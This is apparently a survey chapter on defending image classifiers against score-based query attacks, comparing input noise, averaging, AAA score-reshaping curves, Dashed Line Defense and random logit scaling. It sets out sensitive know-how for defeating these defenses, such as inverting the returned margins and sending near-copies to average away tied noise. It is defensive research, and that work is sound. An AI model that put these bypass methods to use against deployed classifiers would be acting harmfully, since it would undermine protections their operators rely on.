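| Attack and data | Step μ | Failures, no noise | Failures, ν = 0.01 | Failures, ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0% | 43.7% | 48.4% |
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |
| NES, ImageNet | 0.001 | 11.7% | 71.1% | 76.2% |
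| NES, ImageNet | 0.01 | 5.0% | 17.9% | 31.3% |
| ZOsignSGD, ImageNet | 0.001 | 11.4% | 77.1% | 82.5% |
| ZOsignSGD, ImageNet | 0.01 | 31.2% | 33.4% | 37.3% |

Raising the step tenfold removed most of the protection in every case. But a larger step can also weaken the attack itself, as the last row shows. Without any defense, ZOsignSGD failed on 31.2% of the ImageNet pictures at the larger step, up from 11.4% at the smaller one. Noise of 0.02 added only 6 points to that, so at the larger step coarse measurements hurt the attack far more than the defense did. For NES, the failure rate on the undefended network fell with the larger step.

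Square Attack has a similar setting, the share of the picture that the first squares cover. On the undefended ImageNet network, starting at 50% instead of 10% raised the attack's failure rate from 0.3% to 8%. With noise of $\nu = 0.02$, the larger squares instead cut the failure rate from 26.4% to 15.4%. Larger steps helped Bandit less, lowering its failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 69.6% to 62.2% at the same noise level.

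The defender faces a similar limit, since more noise lowers accuracy. Both sides add Gaussian noise to the same image, and a network that still gives useful answers after a random shift of size $\nu$ will often give useful differences over a step of that size too. If so, the attacker can usually use $\mu \approx \nu$, where 30% of the comparisons are wrong, and the 49% in the first row of the earlier table depends on the attacker keeping the default step. Feature noise is an exception, because the defender can choose a layer that amplifies the noise relative to the step.

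### Averaging with and without extra queries

Qin and colleagues tested averaging under two query budgets. In the first, the attacker gets 10,000 queries per repeat, so ten repeats allow 100,000 in total. In the second, the total stays at 10,000 regardless of the number of repeats. The noise was 0.02, the step was 0.001 for the gradient estimators, and the first squares in Square Attack covered 10% of the image. ECO is a combinatorial search over blocks of pixels. The table gives the share of images on which each attack failed.

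| Budget and attack | CIFAR-10, M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 | ImageNet, M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing: NES | 48.4% | 36.1% | 34.2% | 76.2% | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| Growing: ZOsignSGD | 49.3% | 37.4% | 34.9% | 82.5% | 76.1% | 74.0% |
| Fixed: NES | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Fixed: ZOsignSGD | 49.3% | 44.8% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 84.2% | 86.1% |
| Fixed: Bandit | 69.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
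| Fixed: SignHunter | 36.7% | 22.4% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 45.6% | 43.1% |
| Fixed: Square | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| Fixed: ECO | 72.0% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 67.8% | 69.2% |

On ImageNet, averaging helped NES only when the query budget grew. With a fixed budget, repeating measurements leaves fewer queries for further steps. NES measured 60 differences per step on ImageNet, so 10,000 queries allow at most about 166 steps without repeats, and about 16 if each difference is measured ten times. Qin and colleagues also suggest that the better estimates did not make up for the lost steps.

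Square Attack gained on both datasets without any extra queries, partly because it had queries to spare. On the undefended networks in this test it needed an average of 65 queries on CIFAR-10 and 247 on ImageNet, so it can send each query ten times. Averaging also helps by reducing the effect of lucky readings on the recorded best margin. If an attacker takes 1,000 noisy readings of the same true margin, the lowest will typically lie 3.2 standard deviations below the truth. With the standard deviation of 0.04 that *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* measured on CIFAR-10 at $\nu = 0.01$, the recorded margin would be 0.13 too low. Averaging ten answers per reading cuts that error to about 0.04.

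This gain may be smaller than the table shows. For what looks like the same setting without repeats, the supplement gives failure rates of 21.5% on CIFAR-10 and 26.4% on ImageNet, while the table gives 30.1% and 35.3%. Averaging still helps with either baseline. It does not help Square Attack when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change. In that case, ten repeats at a fixed budget raised the failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 70.8% to 81.5%.

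*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* reports weaker results for averaging. On ImageNet with $\nu = 0.01$, averaging ten repeats of each query, with ten times as many queries in total, raised the success rate of SimBA-DCT, which searches along low-frequency patterns, from 10.4% to 11.2%, but lowered Bandit's from 16.4% to 9.2%. Some of Bandit's successes without averaging may have been chance errors on a single noisy answer, which averaging removes. Both attacks also used the default settings of their published code, and averaging ten repeats should not help much if the step size is unsuitable.

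The same paper has a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10 for HopSkipJump, a label-only attack. The attacker sees no scores, so it averages by taking a majority vote over repeated queries. With 10,000 queries in total, five repeats lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%. With 200,000 queries, twenty repeats raised it from 31.0% to 46.6%. Averaging was the better use of queries only once the attack without repeats had almost stopped improving, gaining 2 percentage points between 50,000 and 200,000 queries.

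### The theorem on averaging

Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect on their defense, and they support this with a theorem. It assumes that the margin is Lipschitz-continuous with constant $L$ and that its gradient is Lipschitz-continuous too, with constant $L_1$. Let $f_\nu$ be the smoothed loss, the average of $f(x + \nu v)$ over the defender's noise, and let $f_{\mu,\nu}$ be the same function averaged over the attacker's random step as well. For an attacker who takes $Q + 1$ steps with a constant learning rate $\eta$ and may move at most a distance $R$, Theorem 2 bounds the average of $\lVert \nabla f_{\mu,\nu} \rVert^2$ along the path by

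$$\frac{LR}{\eta (Q+1)} + \eta\left[L^2 L_1 d^2\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu^2 M}\right) + \frac{L L_1^2 \nu^2 d^{5/2}}{\mu} + \frac{L_1^3 \nu^4 (M+1)\, d^3}{2\mu^2 M}\right].$$

More repeats shrink the bound, but not to zero. As $M$ goes to infinity, the last term tends to $L_1^3 \nu^4 d^3 / (2\mu^2)$, which still grows with the defender's noise. Qin and colleagues infer that even unlimited averaging leaves the attacker with an error that depends on $\nu/\mu$.

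That inference does not hold. The theorem is again an upper bound, so a term that remains in it need not correspond to any real difficulty for the attacker. In this case the remaining noise terms come from the proof. With unlimited repeats the estimator is exactly

$$\frac{f_\nu(x + \mu u) - f_\nu(x)}{\mu}\, u,$$

the ordinary finite-difference estimator applied to the smoothed loss. Averaging a function over noise cannot make it steeper, so $f_\nu$ has the same Lipschitz constant $L$ as $f$, as the supplement itself states. The average squared length of the estimator is then at most $L^2 d(d+2)$ for any amount of noise, and the attacker's guarantee is as good as against an undefended model. (This check is elementary, but it is not in the paper.)

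The surplus arises where the proof compares the averaged answers with the noise-free ones. Noise shifts the average answers at $x + \mu u$ and at $x$, and the proof bounds each shift separately and adds their squares. But the two pictures are nearly identical, so the shifts are nearly equal and mostly cancel when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other.

The benefit of averaging levelled off in the experiments because the attack's step was poorly chosen, not because the defense sets a floor on the failure rate. On CIFAR-10 with a growing budget, NES failed on 34.2% of pictures with ten repeats, 33.1% with fifteen and 32.7% with twenty. At the same noise level, NES with a larger step ($\mu = 0.01$), no repeats and 10,000 queries failed on only 6.0%. On ImageNet, the larger step alone cut failures from 76.2% to 31.3%, and adding fifteen repeats with a growing budget cut them to 22.4%.

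### Whether the smoothed loss is the right target

Averaging the noisy answers converges to $f_\nu$, not to the noise-free $f$. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* presents this as a further obstacle for the attacker. In one of its two examples, $F(x) = x^\top x$, the average converges to $x^\top x + d\nu^2$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For an ImageNet picture with $d = 150{,}528$ and $\nu = 0.01$, the estimate is off by about 15.

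The attacker does not need the value, however, only differences between values. The error of 15 is the same at every $x$, so it drops out of every comparison, and the averaged function has exactly the true gradient. The second function is a single unit of a neural network, $\max(0, wx + b)$. Its average over the noise has the slope

$$w\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{wx + b}{|w|\,\nu}\right).$$

Averaging over the noise smooths the kink in the unit's activation function. Where the unit is inactive and the true slope is zero, the averaged function still slopes slightly in the direction that would activate the unit, which may even help an attacker.

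More importantly, the attacker has to fool the noisy model, because the operator adds noise to every picture that arrives, including the finished adversarial one. If the smoothed margin of that picture is below zero and the noisy margins scatter symmetrically around it, the deployed model misclassifies the picture on more than half of all submissions. If the smoothed margin is two standard deviations below zero, the model does so on about 98% of them. EOT was invented to find alterations that keep working under such unpredictable changes. The distinction between $f$ and $f_\nu$ would matter only if the operator answered queries with a noisy model and made the decisions that count with a noise-free one. Even then, the two functions differ little when $\nu$ is small.

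In *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) ran Square Attack for 10,000 steps and repeated every query 10 or 50 times, for up to 100,000 or 500,000 queries per picture. An ordinary attack stops at the first wrong answer, which may be luck if the model is noisy. They therefore also ran a version that keeps lowering the averaged margin until the steps run out, then judged each finished picture by pooling 100 noisy predictions. If the attack had mostly been finding lucky errors, the model should have classified many more pictures correctly in this stricter test. With RND on CIFAR-10, the under-attack accuracy was 53.5% in the ordinary test and 54.3% in the stricter one. On 200 ImageNet pictures, it was 18.5% and 19.5%. The two tests used different attack code, but the similar results suggest that most of the adversarial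 pictures were genuine.

Ali and colleagues compare RND with two random transformations: cropping the image and resizing the crop to the original dimensions, and rotating the image by up to 10 degrees. All the networks were adversarially trained, and the defended ones combined several random predictions into one answer. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Network | Repeats | Adversarial training only | With RND | With crop and resize | With rotation |
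|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32.2% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 48.3% | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10 | 9.8% | 18.1% | 27.5% | 25.6% |

They conclude that RND is vulnerable to 50 repeats while the transformations are not. The table only weakly supports this. On CIFAR-10, the gain from RND fell from 21 points with 10 repeats to about 10 points with 50, but the gain from rotation also fell, from 22 points to about 14. The two settings also use different networks, so the drop may have nothing to do with the repeats.

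RND's remaining 10 points also depend on pooling. When Ali and colleagues took each of the ResNet-18's predictions from a single noisy pass, as RND was designed to do, its accuracy under attack was 37.4%, compared with 36.1% without noise. Part of the drop from the pooled result is due to chance, since a single wrong prediction at any point counted as a success for the attacker. The pooled version's advantage may come partly from averaging, which makes the classifier more robust, as in randomized smoothing, and only partly from confusing the attacker.

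Ali and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2022) among the researchers who had already challenged random transformations as a defense against attackers with full access. They also describe a dilemma from that debate. Training a network to tolerate the transformations keeps its accuracy high but makes the randomness less disruptive for an attacker, while a network that does not tolerate them misclassifies ordinary pictures. Ali and colleagues reply that, against query attacks, the defense gains much more accuracy under attack than it loses on clean images. On ImageNet, rotation lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 15.8 points.

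### Tying the noise to the picture

A defender can make exact repeats of a query useless by computing the noise from the picture itself. The defender hashes the pixel values together with a secret key and uses the resulting unpredictable number to seed the noise generator. The same picture then always gets the same noise and the same answer, so averaging repeated answers gives the attacker no new information.

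The attacker can respond by sending near-copies. Changing one pixel value by a single step on the 0-to-255 scale produces a different hash and therefore new noise, but the true margin barely changes. Averaging over $M$ near-copies works as well as averaging over $M$ repeats did before the noise depended on the hash. NES needs no change because it already sends a different picture for each direction. Larger steps also work as before.

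The operator might respond by computing the hash from a coarse version of the picture, so that near-copies share their noise. This fails in a different way. If the coarse version is the same for $x$ and $x + \mu u$, the attacker observes

$$f(x + \mu u + \nu v) - f(x + \nu v) \approx \mu\, g \cdot u,$$

and the noise has cancelled without any averaging. Noise that changes over distances shorter than the attack step can be averaged out with near-copies, and noise that changes only over longer distances drops out of the comparison. The attacker may have to try a few step sizes to find out which case applies.

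Keeping the preprocessing secret does not help for long either. Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) studied fixed preprocessing such as resizing, cropping and rounding, which weakens label-only attacks if the attacker does not know about it. According to Ali and colleagues, the Sitawarin attack first uses queries to work out the preprocessing and then builds adversarial examples to suit it.

Tied noise also makes chance errors permanent. Suppose noise flips the prediction for a picture in 1% of draws. With fresh noise, an attacker gains little from such a draw, because the next submission of the same picture will probably get the correct answer. With tied noise, the attacker can submit near-copies until one is misclassified, which takes about 100 tries on average, and the model will then misclassify that copy every time.

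## Reshaping the score curve to mislead the attacker

Averaging cannot remove an error that is the same every time, and label-preserving defenses can exploit this. The operator computes the true margin $m$, looks up a false value $D(m)$ on a fixed curve, and adjusts the logits so that the gap between the top two classes equals $D(m)$. The top class does not change, so accuracy stays the same, and an attacker who reads only the predicted class sees no difference.

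The curve has to fall over part of the margin scale, so that an attacker's real progress looks like a setback. It also has to stay close enough to the true margin that the scores are still useful to customers. Designers therefore divide the scale into intervals and distort the margin separately in each.

The margins here are differences between logits, not between scores. An attacker who sees only the scores can still compute the margin, because the logarithm of the ratio of the top two scores equals the difference between their logits.

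### The two AAA curves

Chen and colleagues call their defense Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA. It divides the margin scale into intervals of length $\tau$, by default 6. The midpoint of the interval that contains $m$ is

$$c = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{m}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The linear version mirrors the margin around this midpoint:

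$$D_{\text{lin}}(m) = c - \alpha\,(m - c), \qquad \alpha = 1.$$

The sine version adds a wave to the true margin:

$$D_{\sin}(m) = m - \alpha\tau \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi (m - c)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.7.$$

| True margin | AAA-linear returns | AAA-sine returns |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 7 | 11 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 |

Suppose an attacker's current picture has a true margin of 10, in the interval from 6 to 12, and AAA-linear returns 8. If the attacker tries a square that lowers the true margin to 8, AAA-linear returns 10, and the attacker discards the square. The attacker keeps a square that raises the true margin to 11, because AAA-linear then returns 7. A random search therefore drifts toward a true margin of 12, where the returned margin is just above 6. From there, only a single change that takes the true margin below 6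 looks like progress, and that change must lower the true margin by almost a whole interval. A larger $\tau$ makes that jump harder.

AAA-sine reverses only part of each interval. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the curve falls where it should rise over about 43% of the interval, here between 7.7 and 10.3. As an attacker lowers the true margin from 12 to 10.3, the returned margin drops from 12 to 6.2. After that, every small improvement looks worse, and escaping takes a jump of about 4.2 in the true margin. The operator cannot make the wave much taller. The lowest value in the bottom interval is 0.19 at $\alpha = 0.7$ and would be negative above roughly $\alpha = 0.73$. No set of logits can produce a negative margin without changing the predicted class.

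### Fitting the logits to the curve

Chen and colleagues use the same adjustment to calibrate the scores. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with a score of 80% are correct. A standard remedy for an overconfident network is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant $T$. AAA takes the top score after this division as its target $p^*$ and searches for logits $z$ that minimize

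$$\left| M(z) - D(m) \right| + \beta \left| \sigma(z) - p^* \right|,$$

where $M(z)$ is the gap between the top two adjusted logits, $\sigma(z)$ is the top score, and $\beta = 5$ sets the weight of calibration. The softmax function rules out a closed-form solution, so the operator runs 100 steps of a gradient-based optimizer on the logits alone. On a CIFAR-10 network this raised the time per picture from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds. The operator chooses $T$ on held-out pictures with the defense switched on.

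The two terms can conflict. The cat picture in the earlier example has logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0, so its true margin is 0.5 and AAA-linear should return 5.5. With three classes, a margin of 5.5 requires a top score of at least 99.2%, while the true score is 57.4%. The optimizer can't meet both targets, so it must give up one or settle between them. In Chen and colleagues' plot of an attacked CIFAR-10 picture, the calibration term pulls the returned margin below the designed curve, but the margin still moves in the opposite direction to the true margin almost throughout. They report a lower average calibration error, but that average is weak evidence about borderline pictures like this one.

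AAA-linear works very well against attackers who don't adapt. Chen and colleagues attacked a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack, allowing changes of up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. After 2,500 queries, the undefended network classified 0.1% of the pictures correctly. Accuracy was 49.2% with input noise, 67.4% with adversarial training and 80.6% with AAA-linear. That last figure was 81.4% after 100 queries, so the next 2,400 lowered it by less than one point. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 steps, a WideResNet-50 was 62.5% accurate with AAA-linear and 50.5% with input noise, compared with a clean accuracy of 77.2%.

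QueryNet, which trains substitute networks on the target's outputs, was the strongest attack in these tests and reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 49.6%. The attacker can compute gradients from a substitute, which may be why AAA's curve was less effective against QueryNet than against Square Attack.

### Reversing direction

An attacker who knows about the curve has a simple reply, and the chain rule shows why. The returned margin depends on the picture only through the true margin, so its gradient is

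$$\nabla_x D(m(x)) = D'(m)\, \nabla_x m(x).$$

The curve can rescale or reverse the gradient but cannot otherwise change its direction, apart from slight disturbances caused by the calibration term and the optimizer's errors. The attacker therefore only has to find out which way to move along the gradient's line.

Chen and colleagues tested one attacker who searched in both directions and another who searched only in the direction opposite to the usual one. These attackers cut the under-attack accuracy of AAA-linear from 81.4% to 62.9% and 57.3%, respectively. The accuracy of AAA-sine fell only slightly, from 78.3% to 76.7% and 76.4%. They concluded that the smooth curve misleads both kinds of attacker, but they limited each attack to 100 queries.

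Two groups have since published the same stronger attack separately. Dashtbani and colleagues call it Pendulum, and Fu and colleagues call it the reverse tactic. It changes one rule of Square Attack:

1. Accept candidates that lower the returned margin, as usual.
2. After $k$ failures in a row, accept only candidates that raise it.
3. After another $k$ failures in a row, go back to step 1.

On the AAA-sine curve with $\tau = 6$, an attacker who starts at a true margin of 12 gets down to 10.3 and then gets stuck. After the switch, the attacker raises the returned margin until it peaks at 11.8, where the true margin is 7.7. After the next switch, the attacker lowers the returned margin again, which brings the true margin down through 6 to 4.3. Two more switches, at 4.3 and 1.7, bring the true margin to zero. At $k = 10$, the four switches themselves waste only 40 queries.

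The real attack is slower, probably because the returned margin rises on both sides of a dip. From 10.3, the attacker may just as easily climb back toward 12 and beyond without being able to tell from the answers, although it only has to reach a margin of zero once.

Dashtbani and colleagues ran Pendulum on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a ResNet-18, AAA-sine at $\tau = 4$ and up to 10,000 queries.

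| Attack on AAA-sine | Attack success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 45.8% | 115 |
| Pendulum, k = 5 | 74.9% | 2,370 |
| Pendulum, k = 10 | 81.4% | 2,946 |

The averages count only successful attacks, so they understate how many queries the extra successes require. If the 45.8% of pictures on which the plain attack succeeds still take about 115 queries each, the additional 35.6% take about 6,600 each. An attacker who does not adapt cannot get these extra successes just by making more queries. In another of Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased the plain attack's success rate only from 44.0% to 46.2%.

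Fu and colleagues used ImageNet networks, $\tau = 6$, $k = 23$ and a budget of 2,500 queries. On RegNet-Y, a convolutional network, reversing lowered accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% for AAA-sine and from 79.9% to 17.5% for AAA-linear. Since the average successful Pendulum run at $k = 10$ took more than 2,900 queries, a larger budget would probably have lowered the AAA-sine figure further.

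*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports a third test, which attacked ViT-B/16, a transformer, on ImageNet with only 1,000 queries per picture. Reversing raised the success rate against AAA-sine from 26.7% to 40.5%. Averaging ten repeats of each query lowered it to 21.9%, presumably because the defense is deterministic and repeated queries only use up the budget.

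### Two branches instead of one curve

Fu and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit the curve's smoothness. On any smooth stretch, the returned margin either rises or falls as the true margin rises, so an attacker who tries both directions will eventually pick the right one. Their Dashed Line Defense (AISTATS 2026) breaks the curve into short pieces that alternate between rising and falling.

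Let $b = \tau \lfloor m/\tau \rfloor$ be the lower end of the interval that contains the true margin, and $r = m - b$ the distance above it. With a constant $h$ between 0 and 1, the operator returns

$$D(m) = \begin{cases} b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r & \text{if } r/\tau \in S \quad \text{(upper branch)} \\ b + h\tau - h\,r & \text{otherwise} \quad \text{(lower branch).} \end{cases}$$

The set $S$ is a series of narrow stripes. In the main experiments, $\tau = 6$, $h = 0.3$, and each stripe and each gap covers 2% of the interval, or 0.12 logits. On a graph, the two branches in each interval form a dashed "less than" sign. The operator needs no optimizer because changing the top logit is enough. The returned margin never differs from the true one by more than $\tau$.

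| True margin | Lower branch | Upper branch |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

A better picture gets a lower value on the upper branch, as it should, but a higher value on the lower branch. Every lower-branch value in an interval is also below every upper-branch value in that interval, so the attacker can get stuck. Suppose the attacker accepts a picture with a true margin of 10 that falls on the lower branch and comes back as 6.6. If the attacker then improves the true margin to 8, the new picture comes back as 7.2 or 9.2, depending on the branch, and the attacker rejects it either way. (With the stripes Fu and colleagues used, 10 does fall on the lower branch, and 8 comes back as 9.2.) No picture with a true margin between 6 and 10 can come back below 6.6, so the attacker needs a single change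 that lowers the true margin by more than 4.

An attacker who reverses direction and seeks higher values falls into the opposite trap. The attacker accepts the picture at 8, which returns 9.2, and then rejects any further improvement within the interval because it returns less than 9.2 on the upper branch and at most 7.8 on the lower one.

### What the two theorems say

Fu and colleagues prove their results for a randomized version, in which the operator picks the upper branch with probability $p$ at each query. They assume that the picture's true margin starts at $\tau$ or more and that each step changes the margin by less than some amount $s$.

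Theorem 4.1 concerns an attacker who follows the usual rule and has unlimited queries. The probability of success is at most

$$p^{\left\lfloor (\tau - s)/s \right\rfloor}.$$

The exponent is the smallest number of candidates the attacker must accept while crossing the lowest interval. All of them must land on the upper branch, because one lower-branch value blocks everything that follows. With $\tau = 6$, $p = 0.5$ and steps below 0.5, the bound is 1 in 2,048.

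Unlike the theorems about input noise, this one limits what the attacker can achieve. The bound depends heavily on the step size, though. It is 25% if a step can change the margin by up to 2, and 100% from 6 upwards. Square Attack takes its largest steps early, and in the experiments, following the usual rule, it succeeded on 27.7% of pictures with a WideResNet-50. Some of those pictures may also have started with a margin below $\tau$, where the theorem does not apply.

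Theorem 4.2 concerns the attacker who reverses direction. Even if every candidate is a true improvement, the expected number of reversals is at least

$$2\left\lfloor \frac{\tau - 2s}{s} \right\rfloor p\,(1-p).$$

For $\tau = 6$, $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.5$ this gives five reversals. If each takes 23 failed queries, the attacker wastes 115 queries out of 2,500. This bound is too low to explain why reversing fails in practice, because the proof makes a generous assumption about the attacker. A real attacker often proposes worse pictures and cannot tell them from better ones by the returned margin alone.

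### How the defenses compare under four attacks

Fu and colleagues ran four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, with 2,500 queries each and a perturbation budget of 0.05. The "standard" version uses the usual rule, and "reverse" is the direction-reversing attack. "Explore" accepts a worse candidate half the time, and "annealing" accepts one with probability $\exp(-\Delta/t)$, where $\Delta$ is the increase in the returned margin and $t$ is a "temperature" that shrinks over time.

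The table gives under-attack accuracy. Input noise alone costs accuracy before any attack begins, leaving between 95.7% and 98.6% of these pictures correct.

| Network | Attack | No defense | Input noise, ν = 0.01 | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | Standard | 1.6% | 46.4% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| | Explore | 36.4% | 52.8% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
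| | Annealing | 58.1% | 56.7% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| | Reverse | 5.9% | 55.5% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| RegNet-Y | Standard | 3.1% | 49.8% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| | Explore | 32.4% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| | Annealing | 61.5% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |
| | Reverse | 6.9% | 57.6% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |
| MaxViT-T | Standard | 15.1% | 71.3% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
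| | Explore | 56.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% | 78.7% | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| | Annealing | 78.0% | 78.4% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 82.2% | 81.4% |
| | Reverse | 39.1% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 56.3% | 40.6% | 90.9% |

The Dashed Line column is for the deterministic version, and the randomized version came within about two points of it everywhere. Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result on all three networks. On the WideResNet-50, its lowest figure is 60.9%, compared with 53.1% for the stronger input noise, 36.8% for AAA-sine and 22.2% for AAA-linear. The table also shows that it withstands the reversing attack that breaks AAA.

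The defense's "worst case" of 60.9% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the annealing attack, which hardly works even without a defense. Annealing leaves the undefended WideResNet-50 at 58.1%, while the standard attack leaves it at 1.6%. In a second set of tests, which limited the Euclidean length of the change, annealing left MaxViT-T at 81.6% undefended and 81.5% with Dashed Line Defense.

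The settings suggest why annealing is so weak. The temperature starts at 25 and falls by 0.3% per step. At first the attacker accepts 92% of the candidates that raise the margin by 2, and after 800 steps it still accepts about 41% of them. The search is therefore close to a random walk for roughly the first third of the budget. If the attacker then rejects 20 candidates in a row, the temperature returns to 25 and the walk starts again. Fu and colleagues say they chose the settings to favour the attacker, and annealing did do better against their defense than the other three attacks. They also describe the result as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on, but the claim covers only these four attacks, and a better one could push the accuracy well below 60.9%.

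The defense is not very sensitive to how its stripes are set. With a larger perturbation budget of 0.07, the standard attack made progress only when the upper branch covered more than 90% of each interval. Reversing worked only when that branch covered less than 1.5%, which makes the curve almost continuous and similar to AAA-linear. Wider stripes also helped the reversing attacker. A larger $\tau$ steadily strengthened the defense but also distorted the scores more.

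### Averaging the branches and telling them apart

The randomized version has a weakness that Fu and colleagues point out themselves. Over many repeats of the same query, the average returned margin is

$$p\,\big[b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r\big] + (1-p)\,\big[b + h\tau - h\,r\big] = b + h\tau + (p - h)\,r.$$

The averaged curve has a slope of $p - h$ within each interval, or 0.2 with the settings above. It also jumps upward from one interval to the next, so it rises everywhere. An attacker who averages enough answers can therefore use the ordinary rule again.

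Averaging out the noise takes many queries, however. In the middle of an interval the two branches are 3 apart, so a single answer has a standard deviation of 1.5. An improvement of 0.5 shifts the average by only 0.1, so the attacker has to query each picture about 450 times to bring the standard deviation of the comparison down to 0.1.

Keeping the larger of the two answers takes far fewer queries. Fu and colleagues describe an attacker in their appendix who repeats a query until two different values appear. The larger value must come from the upper branch, which always rises with the true margin. Fu and colleagues give the expected number of queries as $1 + 1/(p(1-p))$, which is 5 at $p = 0.5$. The correct formula is $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which gives 3, because the attacker needs one query for the first value and, on average, two more to see the other. Choosing $p = h$ would flatten the averaged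 curve within each interval but would not stop this attacker.

Fu and colleagues therefore recommend the deterministic version, which always returns the same value for a repeated query. An attacker could instead send slightly altered copies of a picture. The stripes are only 0.12 wide, so small changes could move the true margin back and forth between branches, and the attacker could average the answers or keep the largest. All four of the attacks Fu and colleagues used evaluate each candidate using a single answer, so they did not test how well the deterministic version resists this approach.

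An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ may not need extra queries at all. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot determine which branch an answer came from, but the formula gives it away. Both branches stay inside their own interval, and within it they never overlap: values less than $h\tau$ above the interval's lower end come from the lower branch, and values above that point come from the upper one. From a returned margin $y$ the attacker can compute $b = \tau\lfloor y/\tau \rfloor$ and then

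$$m = \begin{cases} b + \dfrac{h\tau - (y - b)}{h} & \text{if } y - b < h\tau \\[2ex] b + \dfrac{(y - b) - h\tau}{1-h} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A returned margin of 6.6 is 0.6 above the lower end of its interval, which is less than 1.8, so the true margin is $6 + 1.2/0.3 = 10$. A returned margin of 9.2 is 3.2 above the lower end, which is more than 1.8, so the true margin is $6 + 1.4/0.7 = 8$. The attacker now sees the improvement from 10 to 8 and accepts it. The calculation works for both versions of the defense and does not require the stripes. It follows from the published formula, but Fu and colleagues' experiments do not include it. Rounding the returned scores would make the recovered margins somewhat less accurate. Keeping $\tau$ and $h$ secret would help only until the attacker estimated them, for instance by sending a series of gradually changing pictures and plotting the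 returned margin to see where it jumps.

The same trick reverses AAA-linear, apart from the errors its optimizer introduces. Mirroring the returned 8 around the midpoint 9 recovers the true margin of 10. The trick fails on AAA-sine, which returns 9 for true margins of 6.6, 9 and 11.4. To resist both attacks, a curve would have to combine AAA-sine's overlap with the breaks of Dashed Line Defense, so that neither a single answer nor a change of direction reveals the true margin.

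## Rescaling the scores and misdirecting the gradient

An attacker can undo a fixed curve because each returned margin corresponds to only a few possible true margins. Two defenses from 2026 keep the predicted class without using a fixed curve. Random Logit Scaling (RLS) multiplies all the logits by one random number, so the same true margin can produce a returned margin of almost any size. The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) uses the network's own gradients to choose scores for each image that steer the attacker's search in a poor direction.

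### One random factor for every logit

Dashtbani and colleagues, who published RLS in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, draw a new factor $m$ for each query, uniformly between $a$ and $b$, and multiply every logit by it:

$$z'_k = m\, z_k, \qquad m \sim \mathcal{U}(a, b).$$

In the main tests, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 10, 100 or 1,000. For any two classes $i$ and $j$, the new scores satisfy $p'_i/p'_j = (p_i/p_j)^m$, so a positive factor $m$ never changes which class comes first. A factor above 1 makes the network look more certain than it is, and a factor below 1 makes it look less certain. The table shows this for a picture with logits of 4, 3 and 1.

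| Factor m | Top score | Second score | Third score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.446 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.760 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.9999 |

In logits, the returned margin is $m$ times the true margin. When $m$ ranges from 0.5 to 10, an attacker who lowers the true margin by a tenth sees the returned margin rise in 44% of comparisons. Even when the attacker halves the true margin, the returned margin rises in 22% of them.

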